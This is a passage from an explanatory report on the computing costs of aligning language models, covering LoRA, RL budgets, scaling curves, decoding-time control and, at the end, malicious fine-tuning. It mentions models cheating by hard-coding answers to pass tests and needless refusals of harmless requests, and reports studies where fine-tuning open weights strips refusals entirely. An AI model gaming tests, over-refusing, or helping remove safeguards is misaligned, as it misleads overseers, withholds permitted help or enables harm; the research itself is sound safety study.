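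Stale answers can also look worse than they are. In the training system described in *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one update old, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change and so to become stale. The result shows that the stale answers were about as good, but it doesn't show whether a model learns as much from them.

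Answers also become stale after they are finished, while they wait for the training chips. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates this delay from the one during writing. It counts the waiting time in full, but weights updates made while the model is still writing by how much they changed its probabilities for the text so far.

### What LoRA saves

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trained parameters. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a small correction:

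new W = W + γ · B · A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain about 131,000 trained weights, 0.8% as many as W. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank, and γ is a fixed scaling factor.

The forward pass takes about as much computation as before, but training no longer needs a gradient for every weight in W. This removes one of the three 2N calculations, so Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts LoRA's computation at slightly more than two thirds of full training's. The memory saving is much larger. Kazakov and Javat's *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that at rank 16, the adapter (all the A and B matrices together) for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 has 43.6 million parameters. At 16 bytes each, these take 0.7 GB. The reference model needs no extra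 memory, because switching off the adapter restores the starting model.

| Method | FLOPs per token, full | FLOPs per token, LoRA | Memory, full | Memory, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6N | 4N | 128 GB | 17 GB |
| DPO | 8N | 6N | 144 GB | 17 GB |
| GRPO | 12N | 10N | 160 GB | 33 GB |
| PPO | 20N | 16N | 288 GB | 49 GB |

The PPO row is for a setup in which the value model also uses LoRA and has its own copy of the frozen weights. LoRA doesn't shorten online training much, since the model still has to generate every answer, but it lets a developer train on far fewer chips.

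### Whether LoRA matches full training

Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even at rank 1. The company tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of problems and Qwen3-8B on a larger, harder set, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training.

The company had expected this result because a reward contains little information. If each answer provides one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them. In supervised fine-tuning, every token carries information, and small adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning on large datasets.

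Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained just 13 parameters, shared across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached only 83%. Some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format, because the untrained model scored 88.2% in another evaluation in the paper. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full training. Training very few parameters can achieve much of the improvement, but the last few percentage points seem to require training more of them.

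Two other comparisons are less favourable to LoRA. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports average mathematics scores of 40.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training, 42.5% after training with LoRA and 44.9% after full training. LoRA shows no gain if the paper's six accuracy figures are averaged directly. DoRA, a variant that handles the size and direction of the weights separately (unrelated to the DORA system), scored highest, at 46.6%. Every method used the same learning rate, which may have put ordinary LoRA at a disadvantage.

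Kazakov and Javat found that LoRA could fail suddenly as the rank increased. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 78.1% at rank 8, about the same as the 77.3% from full training, but 73.1% at rank 64 and only 4.7% at rank 128. They used one learning rate for all ranks and made a single pass through the data. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, so the collapse depends on the combination of settings, not on rank alone. On logic puzzles, LoRA scored 11.8% and full training 19.1%, but each was run only once.

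LoRA therefore looks like a good substitute for full training on mathematics when the developer tunes it carefully. There is less evidence about training on guidelines. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, cites a test of RLHF with PPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full training. The argument about information also suggests that LoRA has enough capacity for this kind of training. Even if a reward model's score provided four bits per answer, one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts would provide only 124,000 bits.

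LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are similar. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structures in the weight matrices. In a reinforcement learning run described in *What Broke & Why*, LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full training did, and left the layers that convert tokens to and from the network's internal numbers unchanged.

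## What real training runs have consumed

In 2022, aligning a model took very little computing compared with pretraining it. Ouyang and colleagues reported their figures in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, the latter being 1.6% of the pretraining figure. A modern chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second could do the arithmetic for that reinforcement learning in about 3,600 hours.

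By late 2026, some developers were spending more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Lambert compares three models, in GPU-hours:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

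Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that pretraining used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks and reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks.

The last row is less certain. Thinking Machines disclosed that pretraining Inkling 2 Small took under three days but did not give the number of chips, so Lambert assumed about 1,500. With 3,000 chips, the ratio would be about 2. The ratio is high partly because pretraining used so few GPU-hours. Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning took only a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's.

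The rows are hard to compare because the chips differ, and Beam's are much faster than DeepSeek's. Within a row, reinforcement learning's share of the GPU-hours is larger than its share of the arithmetic.

Only outside estimates exist for the largest American developers. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. Lambert reproduces the firm's later estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI, in which pretraining falls from 67% of their combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, when post-training reaches 55%. The remainder, presumably mostly for serving users, grows from 28% to 38%.

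These shares cover everything the two companies run, including experiments, so they don't give the ratio for any one model. A company can also post-train the same base model several times. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, and its models improved for 18 months through post-training alone.

### Why agent tasks cost so much

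InstructGPT wrote one answer to each prompt and got a score. An agent works in turns: it runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result and decides what to do next. Lambert reproduces Microsoft's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production training run:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
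| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a run had equal numbers of instruction-following and software-engineering rollouts, all of median length, instruction following would take up 2 of every 95 minutes of rollout time. The difference in chip time may be smaller, because a software-engineering agent spends some of its 93 minutes waiting for tests to finish. But the agent's context grows with every turn, so each new token takes more memory and computation than the last.

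A few very long rollouts add to the cost. In Beam's run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took over an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts, averaging about four minutes of chip time each, including weight updates.

GPU-hours for the model don't include the sandboxes, or isolated computers, that agents need to work on. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments, using up to 883,006 virtual processors at once.

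Many tasks also need a second model as a grader. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes training on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, many with a grader that examined how the model approached the problem as well as whether its code passed the tests. Lambert also cites OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the computing being monitored.

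### How much of this pays for alignment

Most of this computing is used to improve models at coding, mathematics and agent tasks. Developers seldom publish how much they spend on teaching a model to follow guidelines, but some details of these runs give a rough idea of the amount.

The best-known figure for Beam, 7.1 million GPU-hours, covers only the "agentic expert", one of the two experts that Reflection merged into Beam. Reflection describes the reinforcement learning for the other, the "alignment teacher", as a series of "shorter runs", with people regularly checking the results. The figure is therefore almost no help in estimating how much compute was used to align Beam.

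Even for the alignment teacher, much of the training covered general skills. In supervised fine-tuning, 58% of its examples were shared with the agentic expert. Safety examples, including attempts to trick the model and harmless requests it should not refuse, made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning examples and only 0.18% of the tokens. About 3% of the reinforcement learning mixture taught the model to admit when it did not know a fact. These are shares of the data, not of the computing, which varies widely per example.

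The figures for DeepSeek R1 give an upper limit on the computing used for alignment. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an earlier model trained purely for reasoning, at 100,000 GPU-hours. If Lambert's figure of 0.14 million includes this, about 40,000 remain for R1 itself. Some of those also went on reasoning, and only the last stage added training in helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning for alignment therefore used at most about 1.5% as much computing as pretraining, close to the figure for InstructGPT.

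Supervised training on guidelines can use even less compute. The advice data that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues totaled only 3 million tokens. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion, nearly eight million times as many.

The final run may be a small part of what alignment costs, though, because developers need many experiments to get it right. Reflection plots results from 318 post-training runs in its account of the alignment teacher. To avoid some of this trial and error, the team looked for a way to predict which behaviours reinforcement learning would strengthen, and arrived at an equation borrowed from population genetics:

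rate of change of log-odds ≈ 2k · g · p · (1 − p)

Here p is the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, such as needless formatting, and g is how much more reward those rollouts earn than the others, in standard deviations. The constant k depends on the training recipe, and the team fitted it on a single completed run. For a given g, a behaviour changes fastest when half of all rollouts show it, since p(1 − p) is then 0.25. That product falls to 0.09 at 10% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, so training barely affects a very rare behaviour at first, however good or bad it is. A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains across the 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The team could use the equation for behaviours to identify a reward that was likely to encourage something unwanted and change it before training.

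Some spending on alignment is also impossible to separate from spending on skill. During the agentic expert's training, a judge looked for cheating, such as hard-coded answers, in solutions that had passed their tests, and withdrew the reward for correctness when it found any. This makes the model better at programming and teaches it to be honest about its work. Thinking Machines describes "a large, unified RL run" for Inkling 2 Small, and if that run included training on guidelines, even the company might struggle to give a separate figure for that training.

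A larger model can be better aligned without any change to its alignment training. When Reflection applied the same safety training to a 501-billion-parameter model instead of a 100-billion-parameter one, needless refusals fell by 48.7%, though no accounts would list the extra pretraining as a cost of alignment.

### Predicting the result of a longer run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with the computing used for reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They found that the pass rate on held-out problems follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

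R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. Suppose, using invented values, that it started at 0.30, with a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. The pass rate would be 46% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 55% after 8,000, 59% after 32,000 and 61% after 128,000. Each fourfold increase in GPU-hours would add less, with gains of 9, 4 and 1 percentage points.

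The curve is useful because a developer can fit it early in a run. In the longest run, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. DeepSeek used as many GPU-hours, on older chips, to train R1-Zero, a model more than 80 times as large.

Fitting a curve to each recipe also separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. A recipe that leads in a short run can have the lower ceiling. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision, which brings the generating and training programs' probabilities closer together, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO's or CISPO's also raised it substantially. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO stopped doing, made little difference. Several of the repairs to GRPO therefore seem to affect mainly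 how much compute training takes, while the choice of loss can limit what the model eventually learns.

The sigmoid's ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems. Reflection reports that Beam kept improving with no sign of a plateau, but Reflection also changed the task mixture five times and added harder programming tasks near the end. Beam's results therefore don't contradict the sigmoid. They suggest that developers can postpone the plateau by finding better tasks.

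The curve also assumes that the reward stays accurate. Because of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, a developer who trains on guidelines with a learned reward model could fit a sigmoid closely to scores that no longer reflect how well the model follows those guidelines.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing has to divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Testing many divisions on large language models would be very expensive, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as possible continuations, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution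 and 0 otherwise.

With small budgets, putting nearly everything into pretraining gave the best results, because a weak model solves too few puzzles to learn much from rewards. As the budget grew, extra pretraining helped less and the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning took a far larger share than this of the GPU-hours for Beam and Inkling 2 Small, roughly 63% and 80% respectively. The direction is the same, but the chess percentages come from tiny models on one narrow task and measure FLOPs rather than GPU-hours, so they can't show whether those developers chose well.

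The best division between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Reinforcement learning steadily increased the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt. For all but the smallest model in this comparison, it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that share more effectively. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced the moves the model was already most likely to make. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the likelihood of correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

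Pretraining also made later reinforcement learning more productive. Most of the runs were too short to show where scores would level off, so Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount to the score. The line was steeper for models with more pretraining. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

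### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that such tenfold increases are a poor use of computing. His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the computing used for training, and the other plots it against the computing used for each answer, with computing on a logarithmic scale in both. As Ord read them, the line for training is about half as steep. Using 100 times as much computing per answer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, so the same gain from training would take about 10,000 times as much training computing. He combined this with estimates of how computing per answer trades off against pretraining, and concluded that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would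 take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Ord thought progress had been fast because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. The disclosed runs illustrate this. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised DeepSeek R1's total from 2.8 million GPU-hours to about 4.1 million, an increase of 45%. It would have raised Beam's from about 11 million to 75 million, almost seven times as much.

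Ord also argues, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), that rewards contain far less information than pretraining text. An agent may get a single pass or fail after hours of work. If each of Beam's 100 million rollouts provided one bit, the whole run provided 12.5 megabytes of information about what succeeds.

Counting bits weights them all equally, though, and some of what a model learns from rewards carries over to other tasks. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a part of the run with no training on search or browsing. The slope on OpenAI's charts comes from one early model and one benchmark, and better recipes or more pretraining can make the curve steeper.

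Ord also attributes much of the benefit of reinforcement learning to longer chains of reasoning, which raise the cost of each use of the model. Beam is a partial counterexample. Reflection penalised long answers during training, and the model then scored higher than its supervised starting point at similar lengths and matched its old scores with fewer tokens.

SemiAnalysis takes the 18 months of progress at OpenAI as evidence that reinforcement learning scales well. But much of that progress came while reinforcement learning still used little compute compared with pretraining, as Ord's account would predict. There is little evidence for his exact multipliers, but a developer whose reinforcement learning already uses more compute than pretraining will find it hard to avoid the rising compute requirements he describes. These matter much less for training on guidelines, if that still takes only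 a percent or two of the compute.

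## Training once or paying for every answer

A developer who trains a model pays for the training once, however many questions users ask. Decoding-time control takes less work in advance but makes every answer more expensive. Which method is cheaper depends mainly on how many answers the model will give before the guidelines change.

### The break-even point

If the policy and the reward model each have N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and scoring it takes another 2N. Best-of-16 therefore takes about 64N operations for each token the user sees, compared with 2N for a plain answer. Over a 500-token answer, the difference is 62N × 500, or 31,000N operations.

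DPO takes about 8N per token, so training on 100,000 pairs of 500-token answers takes 8 × 10^8 N. Best-of-16 takes 31,000N per answer, so it has used more compute than DPO training after roughly 26,000 answers. GRPO takes about 12N per token, or 4.8 × 10^9 N for 100,000 prompts with eight answers each. Best-of-16 passes that total after roughly 155,000 answers. These break-even points don't depend on model size, because N cancels out. A service that gives one answer per second would reach the break-even point for DPO in about seven hours and the one for GRPO in under two days.

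Cheaper forms of best-of-n postpone the break-even point. The table keeps the training costs fixed.

| Decoding method | Extra cost per answer | Overtakes DPO after | Overtakes GRPO after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 31,000N | 26,000 answers | 155,000 answers |
| Best-of-16, reward model a tenth of the size | 16,600N | 48,000 | 289,000 |
| Best-of-16, dropping 12 candidates after 100 tokens | 12,600N | 63,000 | 381,000 |
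| Best-of-4 | 7,000N | 114,000 | 686,000 |

Shrinking the reward model can at most double the DPO figure, to about 53,000, because the policy still has to generate 16 answers. Quamar and colleagues came close to this limit by guiding models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters with a 0.3-billion-parameter reward model.

The third row is a simple form of early rejection, in which the reward model scores unfinished answers and the software abandons the weak ones. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) reports that early rejection consistently received higher rewards than best-of-n with less computing. It also saves memory. In the same tests, best-of-120 fitted on one chip but best-of-480 needed four.

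### What the sum leaves out

This calculation applies only if a reward model already exists. Training one with N parameters on the same 100,000 pairs would take 6 × 10^8 N floating-point operations, three quarters as many as DPO. If best-of-16 includes that training, DPO uses less total compute after only about 6,500 answers. The comparison with GRPO doesn't change, because GRPO needs the reward model too.

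Other omissions, if counted, would favour decoding-time control. If the developer makes the DPO pairs by generating five answers to each prompt and scoring them all, the total rises to 1.8 × 10^9 N and the break-even point rises to 58,000 answers. Few developers get the training right at the first attempt. Ten DPO runs on existing pairs would raise the break-even point to about 260,000 answers.

These are still small amounts of computing. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a chip performing 400 trillion operations per second would take about 4.4 hours to do the arithmetic for the DPO run and about 27 hours for the GRPO run. Even AI labels for 100,000 pairs would cost only about $6,000 at 2023 prices. For a model of this size, people's time and the preference data probably matter more than the computing.

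Operation counts are also a poor guide to delay. By the count above, scoring accounts for half the operations in best-of-16. But *DARC* (2026) describes a decoding method that also scores reworded versions of each candidate, and generating the candidates still took at least 96.5% of the time. Scoring four reworded versions added only about 1.5% to the delay. A smaller reward model therefore reduces the delay by less than it reduces the operation count.

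### Measured delays

ARGS, which uses a reward model to score several candidates for every token, took an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt when Wang and colleagues ran it on models with 8 billion parameters. Their own reward shaping method added about 0.03 seconds to a 128-token answer.

Li and colleagues timed several methods on answers of up to 128 tokens. TreeBoN grows a tree of partial answers and prunes the weak branches, and CARDS resamples each segment of an answer until its reward is high enough.

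| Method | Llama-3-8B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.5 s | 5.5 s | 9.5 s |
| Best-of-n | 58.0 s (n = 10) | 22.7 s (n = 5) | 69.4 s (n = 5) |
| TreeBoN | 48.1 s | 25.6 s | 69.4 s |
| CARDS | 45.7 s | 12.9 s | 50.1 s |
| Shifted speculative sampling | 10.7 s | 7.8 s | 13.6 s |

On Llama, shifted sampling achieved about 70% of best-of-10's gain in reward with less than a tenth of the extra time. It requires a DPO run, but only on the draft model, which is about a sixteenth the size of the large model.

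The ratios in this table are more useful than the seconds, because the system was evidently not well tuned. Ordinary speculative sampling, which is meant to be faster than plain sampling, was slower on two of the three models. Best-of-10 took nine times as long as one answer, which suggests that running the candidates side by side saved little time. If a service with spare capacity generated all ten in one batch, users would wait much less, although the amount of computation would be the same. They would still see nothing until the last candidate was finished and scored, whereas a trained model can show its first word at once.

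Token-level methods can save time by making fewer calls to the scorer. For their version of controlled decoding, Chittepu and colleagues trained a network that predicts the value of every possible next token in a single pass, which avoids scoring each candidate separately. *FastGuide* (2026) reduces a similar delay in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Reward guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as best-of-n on these models. FastGuide cut this to 0.9 to 1.3 times by reusing earlier calculations, but kept only part of the improvement in reward.

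### Quality on the same base model

The fairest comparisons start from one model and use the same preference data. Chittepu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B. Best-of-20 with their penalty for harm did not match reinforcement learning with Safe-RLHF, but it gave more helpful answers than SafeDPO, a relative of DPO, and was about as harmless. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, best-of-20 and SafeDPO did about equally well. Best-of-20 still required training a reward model and a cost model, which the team did on two chips. SafeDPO also used two chips, and Safe-RLHF used four.

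The same experiment shows a limit of selection. With no penalty for harm, the selected answers had an average harm score of −3.50, where lower is safer. A penalty weight of 0.6 lowered the average to −4.13, but a weight of 17 lowered it only to −4.52. No weight could bring it to −5, because the software can only choose among the answers the model has written.

Berdoz and colleagues measured how much decoding adds after DPO. The table gives average reward-model scores. Each row uses its own scale, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

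| Model and data | SFT | DPO | DPO with best-of-2 | DPO with alignment-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, OpenRLHF mixture | 3.89 | 4.93 | 5.60 | 7.60 |
| Llama 8B, Skywork | 13.25 | 13.64 | 14.15 | 19.27 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.51 | 3.27 | 3.44 | 3.84 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 5.02 | 6.87 | 6.94 | 7.22 |

On the Llama models, trained with LoRA on a tenth of the preference data, alignment-aware decoding added more than DPO had. On the OLMo models, which had full DPO training on a large dataset, it added much less. Decoding-time control therefore seems to help most when training has been light. Alignment-aware decoding runs the models from before and after DPO together, which adds 1,000N of compute to a 500-token answer. Over 800,000 answers, the added compute would equal that of the DPO run in the break-even example.

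Best-of-2 did worse in the team's human study than it did when scored by reward models. Human raters ranked it last of five methods, below even the SFT model, while plain DPO came second. The reward model that chose between the two answers was trained on only a tenth of the data. Best-of-2 also sampled its candidates at random, whereas the other methods always took the most likely token, and this difference may explain part of the result.

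Quamar and colleagues report a better result for decoding. AdaSearch, which samples more candidates for the opening of an answer, beat DPO on both models they tested for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also won 84% to 93% of comparisons on writing positive film reviews, while supervised fine-tuning won 52% to 63%. The trained models may not have been strong baselines, since the team trained them using LoRA with small batches.

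Without search, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the much larger Llama-405B 64.6% of the time after SFT and 70.9% after DPO. With AdaSearch, it won 84.3% and 84.8% of the time, so search nearly erased the advantage of DPO. Thirty samples from an 8-billion-parameter model also take about 40% less arithmetic than one from Llama-405B. However, the old Pythia-6.9B beat Llama-405B 41% of the time without search, which suggests that the test did not measure general ability well.

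No single score can rank all the answers if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but most decoding methods assume that one can. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) instead look for a mixture of answers that no rival policy can beat more than half the time. On three datasets, their two methods approached the performance of fine-tuned models.

Generating more samples does not always improve the final answer. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, the reward score did not indicate which number of samples gave the most correct answers. The paper proposes a way to estimate the true improvement from a pool of sampled answers. Without such an estimate, a developer may pay for 64 answers per problem when eight would have given better results.

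### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A service with too much traffic for best-of-n can move the extra compute back into training by teaching the model to produce the selected answer on its first attempt. The obvious way is to sample 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tune on the highest-scoring one. This takes 64N per token for sampling and scoring and 6N for training, or 3.5 × 10^9 N for 100,000 prompts of the kind used above. The compute saved when answering users matches this after about 113,000 answers.

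*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) needs fewer samples because it repeats best-of-2. Choosing the better of two answers from a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, and four rounds of best-of-2, each starting from the previous round's model, are equivalent to best-of-16. The practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws one answer from the policy and two from an anchor, a copy of the policy that is updated more slowly. It fine-tunes the policy on the better of the anchor's two answers. If the policy's own answer scores below both, it gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77. Otherwise its reward is zero.

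The number 16 comes from matching the reward that best-of-n implicitly optimises, which is the logarithm of the share of answers that a given answer beats. A median answer beats half of all answers, so its reward under best-of-n is the logarithm of one half, or −0.69. It loses to both of the anchor's answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward here is −2.77/4, which is also −0.69.

J-BOND takes about 26N per token by the same accounting, or 1.3 × 10^9 N for 100,000 prompts. If that many prompts are enough to match best-of-16, J-BOND would use less total compute after about 42,000 answers. On Gemma 7B, it earned more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four KL penalties. Google used it to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1. In the team's summarising experiments, learning only from the winning answers raised the reward more slowly than methods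 that also scored the policy's own answers. *Faster WIND* (2024) proposes a way to speed up this kind of repeated imitation.

Other decoding methods can supply training data too. Berdoz and colleagues built new preference pairs, each matching an answer from alignment-aware decoding with an ordinary sample from the DPO model. After further DPO on these pairs, a model first trained on 10% of the preference data nearly matched one trained on all of it, with no extra computation per answer.

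### Which method suits which service

A firm that answers 1,000 questions a month would need more than two years to reach 26,000 answers, so best-of-16 is probably the better choice if a suitable reward model exists. A public chatbot reaches that number almost immediately, so training is the better choice. Many services can combine the two. If a trained model uses best-of-16 for the riskiest 1% of questions, the extra computation averages 310N per answer and equals that of the DPO run after about 2.6 million answers. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n, so customers who want the extra computation pay for it.

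When guidelines change often, the comparison depends on the number of answers generated between changes. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that best-of-n needs only a new reward model after each change. This advantage is small if the developer must collect new labels and retrain the reward model, which costs nearly as much as DPO. It is large if the scorer is a language model that reads the guideline, because the developer only has to edit the text. It is also large if the developer only wants to rebalance existing rewards, which Quamar and colleagues can do by changing one weight.

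The same flexibility helps when users want different things. Wang and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to train a separate model for each user. LoRA weakens this objection, because a rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 87 MB. However, training each adapter would still require enough data on that user's preferences.

A customer who reaches a model through a company's interface usually can't change its weights. Best-of-n works there because it needs only finished answers, while ARGS and proxy tuning need token probabilities. Another option is to rewrite the user's request before the model sees it. In *P-Aligner*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this, for example by adding background or asking for a safe answer. It took 108 milliseconds, compared with 3.9 to 5.3 seconds to search for a good rewrite each time. On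 one set of 200 requests, GPT-4-turbo's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 4.5% to 68.5%. The size of this increase may partly reflect a judge's preference for longer answers, which such rewrites encourage. The gains were smaller on a benchmark whose requests were already specific.

All of these controls depend on the operator. A company that runs its own service can ensure that every answer passes through the reward model. If it releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the underlying model without the selection step, and doesn't have to remove anything to do so. The downloaded weights do, however, include any trained behaviour.

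## How alignment holds up under malicious fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. In 2023, researchers found that training on a very small set of harmful examples could undo a chat model's refusals, at a tiny fraction of the original cost of alignment. They also found that training on harmless data could weaken refusals by accident, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) recounts.

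### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading training data, then run the training and host the result without releasing the weights. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that the provider does not repeat the expensive alignment training afterwards, and so implicitly assumes that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

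The provider can still screen the data, test the new model, filter its answers and withdraw it. But Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that fine-tuning services' defences were ineffective. Decoding-time control has an advantage here because a customer's data does not change the reward model the provider uses to select answers, but the provider can only select from what the fine-tuned model writes.

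Anyone who has an open-weight model faces none of these checks, and the developer cannot recall the weights. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can often undo post-training protections with little effort, though the amount needed varies and is not always clear. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people already share models modified for harmful uses.

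### How completely models lose their refusals

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, nearly all of them forms of fine-tuning. An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. After the most damaging kind of tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 that researchers had given extra defences.

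The team counted a result only if the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning had fallen by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the grader rated some models very harmful even though they had lost so much ability that they might be of little use to anyone. The reported scores are the worst of many attempts on each model, so they measure what a determined person could achieve rather than what usually happens.

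OpenAI found the same weakness in a much larger model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a version of the model to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version refused nearly 0% of unsafe prompts and kept its general abilities.

Official evaluations in 2026 have mostly tested models as released. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. The model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop exploits as an agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the agency used only prompts and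 did not test a version without its safeguards.

### Losing refusals and gaining dangerous ability

A model that never refuses is dangerous only if its answers are useful, so Wallace and colleagues also tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

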